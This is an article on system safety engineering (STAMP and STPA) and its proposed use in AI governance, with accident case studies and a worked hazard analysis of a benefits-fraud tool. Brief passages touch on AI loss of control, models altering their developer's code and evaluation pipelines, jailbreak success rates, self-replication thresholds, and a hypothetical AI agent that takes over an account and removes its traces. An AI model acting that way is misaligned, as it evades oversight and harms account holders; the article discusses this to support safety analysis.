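# System safety recommendations for AI governance and their adoption

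## What system safety is and how it reached AI governance

System safety is the engineering discipline of identifying, eliminating and controlling hazards through analysis, design and management over a system's whole life. It developed in American missile and space programmes in the 1950s and 1960s, and engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry use it today. It treats the machines, the people who run them and the organisations that set the rules as one system. Practitioners count a failed mission or a polluted river as a loss, along with deaths and injuries. Since about 2020 a small group of researchers has argued that governments and AI companies should adopt the discipline's methods.

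### From missile silos to software

Early aircraft designers built an aircraft with the best knowledge they had, flew it until something went wrong, corrected the design and flew it again. This routine, which the textbook chapter *The History of System Safety* calls "fly-fix-fly", suited low, slow aircraft but not nuclear weapons and spacecraft, which had to be safe the first time.

*An Introduction to System Safety* (2013), a short history by Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT and the discipline's leading theorist, describes accidents with early intercontinental missiles. Within eighteen months of the Atlas F entering service, four of the fleet's 71 missiles blew up in their silos during operational tests. The Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilot error, but these missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the losses to deficiencies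 in design, operations and management. Each engineer had been responsible only for the reliability of his own component, which left nobody responsible for the interfaces between components.

The Minuteman missile was the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA hired Jerome Lederer to head safety, and he built a programme modelled largely on the Air Force's. By 1968, his list of what a safety programme has to deal with included the attitudes of top management, the effect of the legal system on accident investigations, and public sentiment.

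The techniques of that period, such as the fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could produce it, suited electromechanical machines but do not suit computers well. A program does not wear out, and it can do exactly what its developers intended and still do something dangerous. In Leveson's account, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander even though each component worked as specified. The problem was the interaction between the sensors on the landing legs and the software that shut down the descent engines.

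*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) re-examines a more recent accident, the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor after maintenance when gas began to form. An automatic device shut the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded. All the protective equipment had worked as designed. Designers and operators wrongly believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid used for warming. This had been true of an earlier version of the catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests.

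### Safety as a control problem

Leveson responded with a new account of why accidents happen, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she published in 2004 and expanded in her 2012 book, *Engineering a Safer World*. STAMP explains losses as failures to enforce constraints on a system's behaviour, and broken parts are one of many possible causes of such failures.

Hot water in a care home illustrates the basic terms. A *loss* is an outcome that those with a stake in the system regard as unacceptable, such as a resident being seriously burned. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. Scalding water at a bath tap is a hazard because it will burn a resident who is alone and too frail to pull away. The home cannot prevent frailty, so it should control the water. A *safety constraint* is a rule on design or operation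 that keeps the system out of the hazardous state, such as a rule that water never leaves a bath tap above a set temperature.

A controller is any person, device, program or institution that enforces the rule. A *control action* is anything a controller does to enforce it, such as a thermostat cutting off the boiler, a manager forbidding unsupervised baths or an inspector closing a bathroom. *Feedback* is the information a controller receives about the state of the process, such as a thermometer reading or a resident's complaint. Each controller acts on its own picture of the process, which Leveson calls the "process model", and feedback keeps that picture accurate. The *safety control structure* is the hierarchy of controllers, from the thermostat through the caretaker, manager and inspectorate up to the legislature, with control actions running down and feedback running up.

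Now suppose the home receives a warning about bacteria that breed in lukewarm tanks, and the manager tells the caretaker to turn the tank up. The boiler heats the water to the new setting, and a resident is scalded when she turns on the tap. Every part worked as specified, so a more reliable boiler would not have prevented the injury. An investigator looking for a broken part would find none and might blame the caretaker. Using STAMP, the investigator would ask which constraint was not enforced and why. The investigator would find that the only thermometer was on the tank, so the caretaker thought the baths were as safe as before, and that one official checked for bacteria while another checked for burns.

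System safety treats safety as an *emergent property*, which arises from how a system's parts interact and cannot be determined by examining one part alone. Leveson gives the example of a spacecraft valve. An engineer can measure how reliable the valve is, but a statement about the "safety of the valve" means nothing without the valve's context.

Leveson's main evidence that this approach finds more hazards in practice is a comparison at a fertiliser plant. One expert team had used HAZOP, the process industry's standard method, which examines deviations from intended operation. A second team, less than half the size and with less than half the time, used STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. Neither team knew that the plant had since had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but overlooked a missing valve function that contributed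 to the fire, and the STPA team found it. The result is good, but it comes from a single plant, and John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, co-wrote the study. Leveson herself says that scientific comparisons in this industry are only beginning. STAMP is also demanding to use. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a digest of the 2004 paper, notes that the analyst has to model an entire control structure, and that the engineering formalism can be hard to reconcile with accounts of culture and power.

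### The argument reaches AI

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, applied accident investigation to AI in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a 2020 workshop paper later posted to a public archive (Raji and Dobbe, 2024). The paper compared three items from a well-known 2016 list of technical safety problems, by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, with real events. In one of these events, a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software failed to identify the woman, who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the car's operator was looking at her phone. Uber had a way to check on its operators, but managers rarely used it.

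Another of their cases was a tool built on IBM's Watson to advise on cancer treatment, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. When regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. The programme closed before any physician used the tool to treat a patient.

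Raji and Dobbe concluded that the causes lay mostly in interactions among the technology, its users and other stakeholders, and rarely in technical malfunctions. They chose their cases to fit the list, so the paper cannot show how often this is true. It also overstates the Uber finding. It gives the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause, but Dobbe's later chapter reports that the National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's conduct as the probable cause and the company's failings as contributing factors.

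The chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) makes the fullest connection between the two fields. Dobbe wrote it after moving to Delft University of Technology. The chapter draws an implication for AI from each of the seven lessons in *Engineering a Safer World*.

| | Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's implication for AI | Case or tool in the chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Identify and eliminate hazards in the whole system, beyond the model | Predictive policing: a debiased model still serves biased police practice |
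| 2 | Accidents are processes that involve the entire sociotechnical system; chains of events describe them badly | Put constraints on people and institutions as well as on software | The fatal Tesla Autopilot crash of 2016 |
| 3 | Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | State the goal, actions, feedback and process model of the AI system | The Dutch childcare benefits scandal |
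| 4 | Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | Align the mental models of designers, operators and affected people | The Uber crash |
| 5 | Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe | Bring software, and the suppliers behind it, into hazard analysis | Large language models; cloud platforms |
| 6 | Systems drift towards higher risk, in ways that can be predicted and detected | Keep checking safety during operation | Audits, investigations, reporting systems |
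| 7 | Blame is the enemy of safety | Build an organisation that is open to learning | The Boeing 737 MAX crashes |

The third lesson is an example of how system safety applies to AI. A controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, some power to act, feedback, and a model of the process it controls. Dutch authorities, using a system that classified people by risk, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many of the families fell into heavy debt and sold their homes. According to Dobbe, the system used illegitimate data, had no model of how a false accusation affects a household, and had no constraint to prevent one. Dobbe argues that designers would have seen the hazard if they had included the families' finances and health in the model. That is plausible, but it is a judgment made in hindsight, and an agency under pressure to catch fraud might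 never have commissioned the analysis.

The fifth lesson rests on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical material to limit its design, as steel limits a bridge's, so the only limit is how much its makers can understand. She argues that most serious software accidents result from flawed requirements, and that the worst happen when nobody understands what the program should or should not do. Dobbe sees large language models as an extreme case, since developers build them before anyone has settled what they are for. The chapter closes by cautioning that the same flexibility makes process models and control structures hard to write for AI, and that any formal method, including this one, can entrench the power of whoever draws the diagram.

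Heidy Khlaaf came to the question through nuclear regulation. In a 2023 *TIME* article, included in Data & Society's 2024 reading list *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, she criticized the popular comparison between AI and nuclear energy as contradictory, because those who make it consider hypothetical future systems dangerous enough to need regulation but not the harms of existing ones. She argued that a society that cannot prevent algorithmic discrimination today is badly placed to trace the cascading effects of more powerful systems.

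*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, July 2026) is the most recent full statement of the system safety approach to AI. It defines an "AI system" to include procurement, staff incentives and commercial pressure as well as the model and data pipelines. It argues that scores for bias, robustness or alignment are necessary but do not establish safety, because they describe components. It supports this with examples of disasters, from Chernobyl to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, and with the claim that AI is much less novel than its makers suppose.

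Kroll and colleagues also reject treating risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, but *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the same methods to that risk. According to its introduction, some researchers use "loss of control" to mean the sudden escape of a powerful, misaligned system from a developer's laboratory, others a slow surrender of human power through dependence on AI, and others failures of control in present-day products. STAMP suits the subject better than Kroll and colleagues allow, because it already treats every accident as a loss of control, in the sense that some controller did not enforce a constraint. The paper is also evidence against the idea, which Kroll and colleagues share with earlier critics, that people worried about catastrophic AI take no interest in safety engineering.

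Leveson's own remarks on AI are brief. In the 2026 paper she describes how operators have gone from running machines directly to supervising automation that often confuses them, and adds that AI in process control "will exacerbate all of these problems". In *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, Leveson and Thomas (2023) left open the central question of how anyone will assure that a system meets its safety requirements if AI implements some of its components. They were firmer that assurance after the fact is no longer feasible for very large software, and that taking human ingenuity out of complex systems will lead to disaster. MIT's list of STAMP publications includes a study by Ryan Bowers and Thomas of an aircraft under neural-network control, and a paper co-written by Leveson on vision-guided landing for drones. The extension to AI governance is therefore largely the work of Dobbe,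 Kroll and the others, and depends more on their arguments than on her authority.

In April 2026, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University ran a webcast on STPA for systems that incorporate AI (SEI, 2026). After a STAMP workshop at MIT, Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, complained that "AI safety" treats AI as a system when it is only a component of one (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

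### The recommendations and three grades of adoption

Five recommendations recur in this literature. A developer or regulator first defines the system that has to be safe, including its people and institutions. It then analyses hazards early and designs them out where it can. Leveson estimates that 70 to 90 per cent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the first stages of a project. The developer or regulator also gives affected stakeholders, the people who bear the system's consequences whether or not they use it, a permanent role in feedback. It gives safety staff the power to stop work. Finally, it reports and investigates incidents under a *just culture*, an agreed way of handling errors that protects honest reporting and still holds people accountable.

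A government or company can "adopt" one of these recommendations in three senses. A recommendation is *acknowledged* when it appears in an official text. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives the example of the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published a week earlier. That report defines system safety and identifies a need for it, but leaves it out of the executive summary. A recommendation is *required* when it is a binding duty, as system safety was for the contractors who built Minuteman. It is *practised* when there is evidence that people carry it out.

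Companies may adopt safety practices that no law requires, and written requirements may not change what companies do. Shell had procedures for assessing the risk of changes at its Moerdijk plant, but in Leveson's account staff did not follow them effectively when the catalyst changed. Dutch inspectors visited once a year, confirmed that the right documents existed and made a few spot checks on whether anyone used them.

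## Deciding what system has to be safe

The first recommendation is that a developer or regulator decide which losses to consider and what the system includes before any analysis begins. The later steps can only find problems within that scope. For example, if a hospital buys an AI tool for reading scans and its analysts leave the night staff out of the system, they have no reason to ask what a tired doctor does with a wrong reading.

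### Losses first, then the boundary

John Thomas sets out the usual procedure in a chapter of the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Analysts identify the stakeholders, ask what each of them values in the system, and restate every value as a loss. If a town values its electricity supply, the analysts list "loss of power generation" along with deaths, pollution and leaked data. A loss must not name a part or a cause, which rules out "brake failure" and "human error". Thomas also tells analysts to record any loss they decide to exclude.

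Leveson gives such a list for a mission to an outer planet. It begins with deaths on Earth and also includes the killing of any organisms on the planet's moons and the chance that a later mission mistakes germs from Earth for native life. Engineers would not have identified the last of these by studying the spacecraft.

The analyst then sets the system's boundary. Leveson admits that this choice is arbitrary, because a system is an abstraction, but her working rule is to include the conditions over which the designers have some control. The designers of a chemical plant cannot control the wind or where people live, so for them the hazard is an uncontrolled release of chemicals. A hazard must also be a state that the system should never be in. Two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation is a hazard, but flight itself is not, even though it could end in a crash, because aircraft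 are meant to fly. Thomas recommends listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage.

Leveson uses an automatic door to show what happens when the system boundary is too small. For the door alone, the obvious hazard is that it closes on someone. If the door is in a building, people must also be able to get out in a fire. On a train, the door must stay shut between stations but still let passengers escape there in an emergency. Designers have to reconcile these two requirements, and they could not discover the conflict by examining the door alone.

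One weakness of the rule about control is that control depends partly on what the designers have agreed to take on. In 1984 toxic gas escaped from the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India and, by conservative estimates, killed 2,000 people. A system boundary drawn at the factory fence leaves out the town. Yet the company had never told residents to cover their faces with a wet cloth, and Leveson believes that this advice and a prompt warning would have saved many of the lives, if not most. She therefore wants a second analysis, of the larger system, in which zoning laws and evacuation plans are also control actions and each party is responsible for the part it can control. AI needs this second analysis even more, because a developer can reduce its own control, and with it the system it is responsible for, by publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) for anyone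 to download.

The most common sign that a system's boundary is too narrow is that people are harmed even though every part passes its tests. Kroll and colleagues cite a model that helped American health providers identify high-risk patients for extra care. The model used past spending on care to estimate how ill a patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had been worried about bias, but the inequality that produced it lay outside the system they were examining. Dobbe makes the same point about predictive policing, where he would extend the boundary to include the police work that generates the data and the officers who act on the predictions.

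Repeatedly blaming the operator is another sign. When an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali in Colombia, one of the official causes was the crew's failure to go back to basic radio navigation once the flight computer became confusing. Leveson would rather have named a computer that confused and overloaded the crew at a critical moment. Evidence from a different setting should also raise suspicion. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX needed little further proof because it had worked well on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots.

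Thomas allows the list of losses to come from management, customers or government regulations. His examples of stakeholders are users, producers, customers and operators, though his definition would also cover the losses of someone who merely lives downwind. Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang consider who should choose the losses for AI in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They borrow four tests from scholars of regulation: independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to act. AI companies have the capacity and much of the technical expertise, but they are not independent and they represent few people beyond their investors and customers. On this reasoning, a company can do most of the analysis, but someone outside it should help choose the losses.

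### Reliability and safety

Dobbe applied these ideas in his February 2025 response to the International AI Safety Report. The report's glossary defines a "system" as a setup that combines AI models with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. Dobbe objects that this leaves out the user, and therefore also training requirements, working protocols and outright bans, all of which can prevent harm. The glossary defines safety as the property of avoiding harmful outputs, which he considers reliability, not safety. He also complains that the report lists many risks without explaining how they were chosen or whether the list is complete. That complaint is fair by the standard of the *STPA Handbook*, which asks analysts to record what they exclude.

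His main argument applies Leveson's first lesson, that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. To show that reliability is not sufficient, he points out that more accurate facial recognition lets a malicious government persecute a minority more reliably.

The conclusion is right, but the example is an odd one for an engineer. The persecuting government does not regard the arrests as a loss, so its officials think the system is working. The system becomes unsafe only when the victims' losses are on the list, so the example depends on the earlier question of who chooses which losses to include. The explosion at Moerdijk is better evidence because every protective device worked as designed and the owners themselves lost a reactor.

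Dobbe uses weather forecasts in aviation to show how a system can stay safe when one part of it is wrong. A wrong forecast can be expensive, but it seldom endangers an aircraft, because crews correct it with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

This is true of the forecast, but only because other parts of the system are dependable. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), by McDermid, Jia and Habli of the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, makes this point about traditional engineering, where engineers protect a system with backups and parts of different design but still need some elements of very high integrity. Leveson's lesson therefore holds for any single component, but not for all of them at once.

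The checks also have to fail independently of the thing they check. A pilot who checks a weather forecast by looking out of the window does not repeat the forecast's mistakes, but a language model that checks another may well make the same mistakes as the model it checks, especially if developers trained both on the same data. McDermid and colleagues make this criticism of proposals to have AI advisers vouch for the safety of other AI systems.

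Industries with a long safety tradition may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, while some tests of language models have found that jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, succeed tens of times in a hundred. McDermid and colleagues call this a very long way from acceptable, but then question whether it is. That depends on what the model is used for, which the developers' tests leave out. The same failure rate would be embarrassing in a chatbot that recommends novels but intolerable in software that controls a pump.

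Dobbe finally concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He argues that safety requirements come from a context of use and pass down to the components, so a model built for no particular context has no requirements to meet. Making a system more general also puts it in more complicated settings, which bring their own hazards. He thinks developers cannot rule out unsafe outputs by working on the model, because nobody understands the inside of a large model well.

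This supports a narrower claim than the slogan. A fallible general-purpose model can be part of a safe system, just as a fallible forecast can, provided that it has a limited task and that people or devices around it can catch its errors. But no certificate of safety can hold for every use. Dobbe's text is more careful than his heading, since he asks whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe and answers "In some ways, yes." He advises that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler models that engineers can analyse. That is a sensible default, but it should give way where a hospital or an airline can show that the general model, with its checks in place, does better.

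### Whether a model can be safe

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar position in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) by considering misuse. Their best example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that lures the reader to a malicious web page. The email itself is ordinary text with a deadline and a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model writing the email has no access to. To ensure that a model never wrote phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails.

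Disinformation works similarly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy which found that true but misleading stories on social media had fifty times the effect of false ones. A propagandist could have a perfectly truthful model summarise the news, then add misleading context. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites. They also conclude that red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

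The argument depends on the model not knowing its surroundings, and that can change. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an AI system that scans social media, writes the email, takes over the account and removes the traces. Such a system would have most of the context that a model that only writes the email lacks. Their discussion of biological weapons has a similar limit. They say that the information is already on the internet and that the laboratory work is the hard part, but that was a judgment about the models of early 2024. If a later model helps substantially with the laboratory work, it increases the marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do without it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own method would reflect the increase.

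Mulligan and her co-authors say they want to structure this dispute rather than settle it. They object that many safety researchers start from a capability and work out how it might lead to harm, which nearly always leads those researchers to propose changes to the model. Mulligan and her colleagues would start from the harm and work back through everything that contributes to it. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the government built a $14.5 billion flood control system because a levee had broken, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

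They try the method on image-based sexual abuse, the making or sharing of intimate pictures without consent. Developers can clean the training data and test what their models produce. Payment companies can refuse to serve the sites that sell the pictures, software hosts can remove the tools, search engines can stop listing images that survivors report, and the law can require websites to take the pictures down. Groups that work with survivors can judge better than any developer which images are abusive. A developer that looked only at its own model would have missed every measure except the data cleaning and the testing. Work on the model is still useful here, because the model's output can itself be the harm.

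### What tests of a model are good for

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. But the case for testing models goes well beyond these exceptions.

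A model can have dangerous abilities before anyone deploys it. McDermid and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind's first safety framework set thresholds in four areas: a model acquiring resources to run copies of itself, biological threats, cyberattacks and the acceleration of AI research. Testers can find out whether a model can automate an attack on a power grid without knowing who will use the model. If it can, every user has that ability, and the users who pose the greatest risk will not carry out hazard analyses. Traditional safety engineers call something like this a "particular risk". The standard example is an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. The consequences spread so widely that engineers study the event separately, and McDermid and colleagues think the capability thresholds belong in the same category.

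The developer of a general-purpose model also cannot foresee every use. The same model may plan a ship's voyage and write advertisements, and some people download models and use them with no company in between to analyse the use. Car makers have met a smaller version of this problem. Their standard ISO 26262 lets a supplier analyse a "safety element out of context", a part whose vehicle nobody has chosen yet. One of the three York researchers advised on such a part, a flat electric motor. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel, or one to the back axle and one to each front wheel, or use them only at the back. Covering even this handful of arrangements was harder than analysing one real design.

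Finally, a rule has to apply to something an inspector can test. A model has a maker, a version and a release date. Kroll and colleagues include cultural beliefs and "political-economic forces" in the "AI system", and an inspector can't test those. Narayanan and Kapoor call the popular legal threshold of 10^26 training operations arbitrary, and it may be, but a company can work out whether a planned model will exceed it. They concede that clear accountability is much of the appeal of treating safety as a model property, and that the alternative leaves responsibility for misuse "extremely messy".

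These are good reasons to test models, but a good test result does not show that a system is safe. McDermid and colleagues would join the two levels in a modular safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. One module would cover the general-purpose model and its safeguards, a second the version adapted to a particular purpose, a third the wider system, including the people who oversee it, and a fourth the ethical questions, such as who bears the risks and who benefits.

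The hard part is using a finding from the first module in the third. Suppose tests show that a model performs badly when conditions differ from its training data. For a self-driving car trained in France, engineers would have to ask whether German road signs have the same size and meaning, and a car going from the United States to Britain would raise larger questions. McDermid and colleagues say nobody yet has a method for identifying the specific hazards that such general weaknesses create.

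The one setting where a developer does not have to guess how its models will be used is its own company. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats a typical frontier AI developer as a sociotechnical system, with the edge of the organisation as the boundary and the internal use of its models as the process to control. It focuses on internal use because the danger is especially acute where models can change the company's code and infrastructure, and perhaps the pipelines that train and evaluate them. This boundary fits Leveson's rule about control very well, because the developer employs the users and can change the rules quickly.

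This answers the objection about unforeseeable uses for one important class of risks, but not for customers' misuse of a released model. The analysis is also a proof of concept, based on a generic company reconstructed from public documents and not presented as a description of any real developer. A company with access to its own operational data could apply the same procedure and learn much more.

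### Present harms and catastrophes

The sharpest disagreement in the field is over which losses should go on the list. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports no consensus about which research topics the term covers, so its meaning can't resolve the disagreement. Kroll and colleagues begin with harms that have already happened, such as lost jobs, lost benefits and intrusive surveillance. They refuse to start from disasters caused by future inventions because, they argue, the community concerned with such disasters has converged on a narrow set of technical solutions and ignored the lessons of safety science, and its scenarios draw attention away from systems already in use.

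System safety does not require analysts to exclude hypothetical losses. The discipline developed around weapons that had to be safe the first time, and Leveson's list of losses for an outer planets mission includes harm to organisms that may not exist. Thomas counts any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable. A rule against hypothetical losses would have excluded some of the losses that the method is best at catching.

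Kroll and colleagues have a stronger case when they insist that risk arises among the parts of a specific system. These methods can't be used to analyse a story in which an unspecified superintelligence escapes from an unspecified laboratory, because it has no controllers, no feedback and no constraint that somebody failed to enforce. Researchers who use the methods to study catastrophic risk have to specify the system, as the study of internal use does. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* offers a framework for doing this, which practitioners can use to trace how the AI systems they are responsible for might slip out of control. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, avoids the word "accident" so that the analysis also covers deliberate misuse. This is close to existing practice, because engineers already use STPA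 for cybersecurity, where someone usually intends the losses.

Engineers can list both kinds of loss, but they have a limited budget for preventing them, and the method gives little help in dividing it. They may rank losses by severity, as Leveson does for a robot that services the heat tiles of the Space Shuttle, with the loss of the orbiter and its crew at the top and damage to the robot at the bottom. Such a ranking will always put human extinction above wrongly refused benefits. People usually argue for moving a loss down the list because it is improbable, but Leveson distrusts estimates of probability. Kroll and colleagues therefore have reason to worry that catastrophes will draw attention away from other harms, even if leaving catastrophes off the list is the wrong remedy. Mulligan and colleagues suggest a division of labour that would reduce this competition. Those who deploy an AI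 system would answer for the harms of their own use, and nobody would expect a benefits office to assess the risk of a catastrophe.

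## Designing against hazards

After choosing the losses and drawing the boundary, analysts have to turn each loss into a rule and find someone to enforce it. STPA, the hazard analysis method that grew out of Leveson's accident model, provides a procedure for this. For example, suppose an agency pays benefits to 100,000 households, of which 1,000 (1 per cent) are cheating. The agency buys a tool that compares government records and flags suspicious-looking households. It then reclaims money from the households it thinks it has overpaid.

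### From a loss to an owner

Suppose the tool wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest households, or 4,950 out of 99,000. Even if it also catches every cheat, five out of six flagged households are honest. If the supplier cuts this false-positive rate to 1 per cent, the tool still flags 990 honest households, about as many as there are cheats. Getting that number below ten would require a rate of about one in 10,000, which is very hard to achieve with software that works from incomplete records.

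An analyst using STPA starts with the loss, which is that an honest household can no longer pay its rent. The agency causes this loss by taking money back, not by flagging the household in a database, so the hazard is that the agency is reclaiming money on an untested suspicion. This meets the definition of a hazard because the agency controls whether it happens, never needs it to happen, and will ruin a household with no savings by doing it.

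In the *STPA Handbook*, Thomas derives a safety constraint by inverting a hazard. Here, the hazard that the agency reclaims money on an untested suspicion becomes the constraint that it must not do so. He advises against specifying a solution in the constraint at this stage, because better ones may then be overlooked. Later, the agency can settle on a version that staff can follow, in which it reclaims no money until a caseworker has examined the evidence, told the household the reasons and given it a fair chance to object.

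If the agency keeps to this rule, the honest households it flags, whether 4,950 or 990, receive an unpleasant letter but lose no money because of the flag. The constraint removes the hazard at either error rate, though partly because of how the hazard is defined. Caseworkers will still misjudge some cases, so the agency should list reclaiming money after a mistaken check as a separate hazard with its own constraint, such as a right of appeal to someone outside the agency. Thomas also recommends constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. If the agency takes money without a check, it must find out and repay the household before the rent is due.

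Each constraint then needs an owner. Thomas assigns owners by giving every controller a list of responsibilities that together enforce the constraints. In his example of an aircraft's wheel brakes, the braking computer must pulse the brakes in a skid, while the crew must decide when to brake and must switch the computer off if it malfunctions. Naming "the agency" as the owner is too vague, because no one who works there would know that the job was theirs. The head of payments could instead be responsible for the rule that no reclaim order goes out without a recorded check.

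### The four steps of STPA

The steps are to define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. The agency completed the first step by naming its losses, hazard and constraint.

The analysts model the control structure by drawing a diagram of who controls whom. Parliament makes the rules on fraud, the agency's director sets staffing and targets, caseworkers decide cases, and the payments system moves the money. The *STPA Handbook* warns that an arrow on this diagram shows that someone can give an instruction, not that anyone obeys it. It derives the feedback each controller needs from that controller's responsibilities. The braking computer has to respond to skids, so designers supply it with wheel speeds to detect them. A caseworker has to decide whether a household owes money, so she needs its payslips and its explanation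 as well as the flag. Sometimes the diagram alone exposes a flaw, such as when the results of appeals go to the agency's lawyers but never reach the people who run the tool.

The tool's place on the diagram depends on how people use it. If a caseworker reads the flag and decides for herself, the flag is feedback. If the payments system starts a reclaim whenever a flag appears, the flag is a control action and the tool is a controller. The software may be identical in both cases, so an agency can move from the first arrangement to the second without changing the code, as busy caseworkers stop disagreeing with the tool.

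In the third step, the analysts ask how each control action could be unsafe. Thomas gives four ways and says the list is provably complete. The table applies them to the agency's reclaim orders.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example | Constraint | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is necessary | No caseworker orders repayment after a check has confirmed fraud | Caseworkers must order repayment once a check has confirmed fraud | Head of casework |
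| Someone takes it in the wrong circumstances | The payments system sends an order when no caseworker has checked the case | The payments system must reject any order without a recorded check | Head of payments |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | A caseworker orders repayment while the household still has time to object | Caseworkers must wait until the time for objections has run out | Head of casework |
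| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The payments system goes on deducting money after the household has won its objection | Deductions must stop on the day the household wins | Head of payments |

The first row protects taxpayers. Without it, the agency could satisfy the other three by never reclaiming anything. Each example describes the real circumstances, such as "when no caseworker has checked the case". Thomas considers it a mistake to write "when the system wrongly believes that a caseworker has checked", because the false belief is a cause, which belongs in the fourth step. He also tells analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard may fail.

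In the fourth step, the analysts explain how each unsafe action could happen. One of the handbook's real cases is a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trigger, so the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft, did not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed and increased engine power to stop faster. The aircraft accelerated and hit an embankment.

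The agency's version might begin with an honest family that has moved house. The agency sends its letter to the old address, the rules treat thirty days of silence as an admission, and a caseworker confirms the debt. Everyone has followed instructions. Leveson describes two design principles that would help. First, a controller should treat the state of a process as "unknown" until feedback arrives, so the agency should keep the case open if the family doesn't reply. Second, feedback should show the effect of an action, and a record that a letter was sent does not show that anyone read it. Leveson gives the example of an operator at a US Air Force installation who sent a command to open a relief valve. The lights on the control board indicated that the valve was open, but they registered only that the signal had reached it. The operator left the backup valve closed, and the system exploded.

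Analysts also have to consider correct decisions that people or machines carry out badly. Suppose a caseworker puts a reclaim on hold while a household objects. The household wins, someone lifts the hold, and the original reclaim order takes effect. Leveson describes a similar accident on a B-1A bomber. An engineer in the cockpit commanded the weapons bay door to close while a mechanic had it blocked for maintenance. When the block came off several hours later, the command was still active, and the door closed and killed a worker. She concludes that every command needs an expiry time.

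This last step depends most on the analysts' imagination. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposed a more formal procedure, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly to give analysts a way to find gaps. Even if the four kinds of unsafe action cover every case, a finished analysis may still have missed some causes.

### What a controller needs

The agency's constraint relies on the caseworker, so she needs a goal, the power to act, feedback and a model of the process. These are the four conditions for a controller, which Leveson takes from control theory.

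The caseworker's check becomes a formality if any of the following conditions is missing. Her goal has to include leaving honest people alone, which it will not if her manager counts only the money she recovers. She must be able to close a case and stop the reclaim. She must hear from the household and learn how earlier cases turned out on appeal. She also needs an accurate idea of the household's circumstances and, as Dobbe adds, of the tool's behaviour. At the 5 per cent rate, a caseworker who assumes that a flag usually means fraud is wrong about five in six flagged households.

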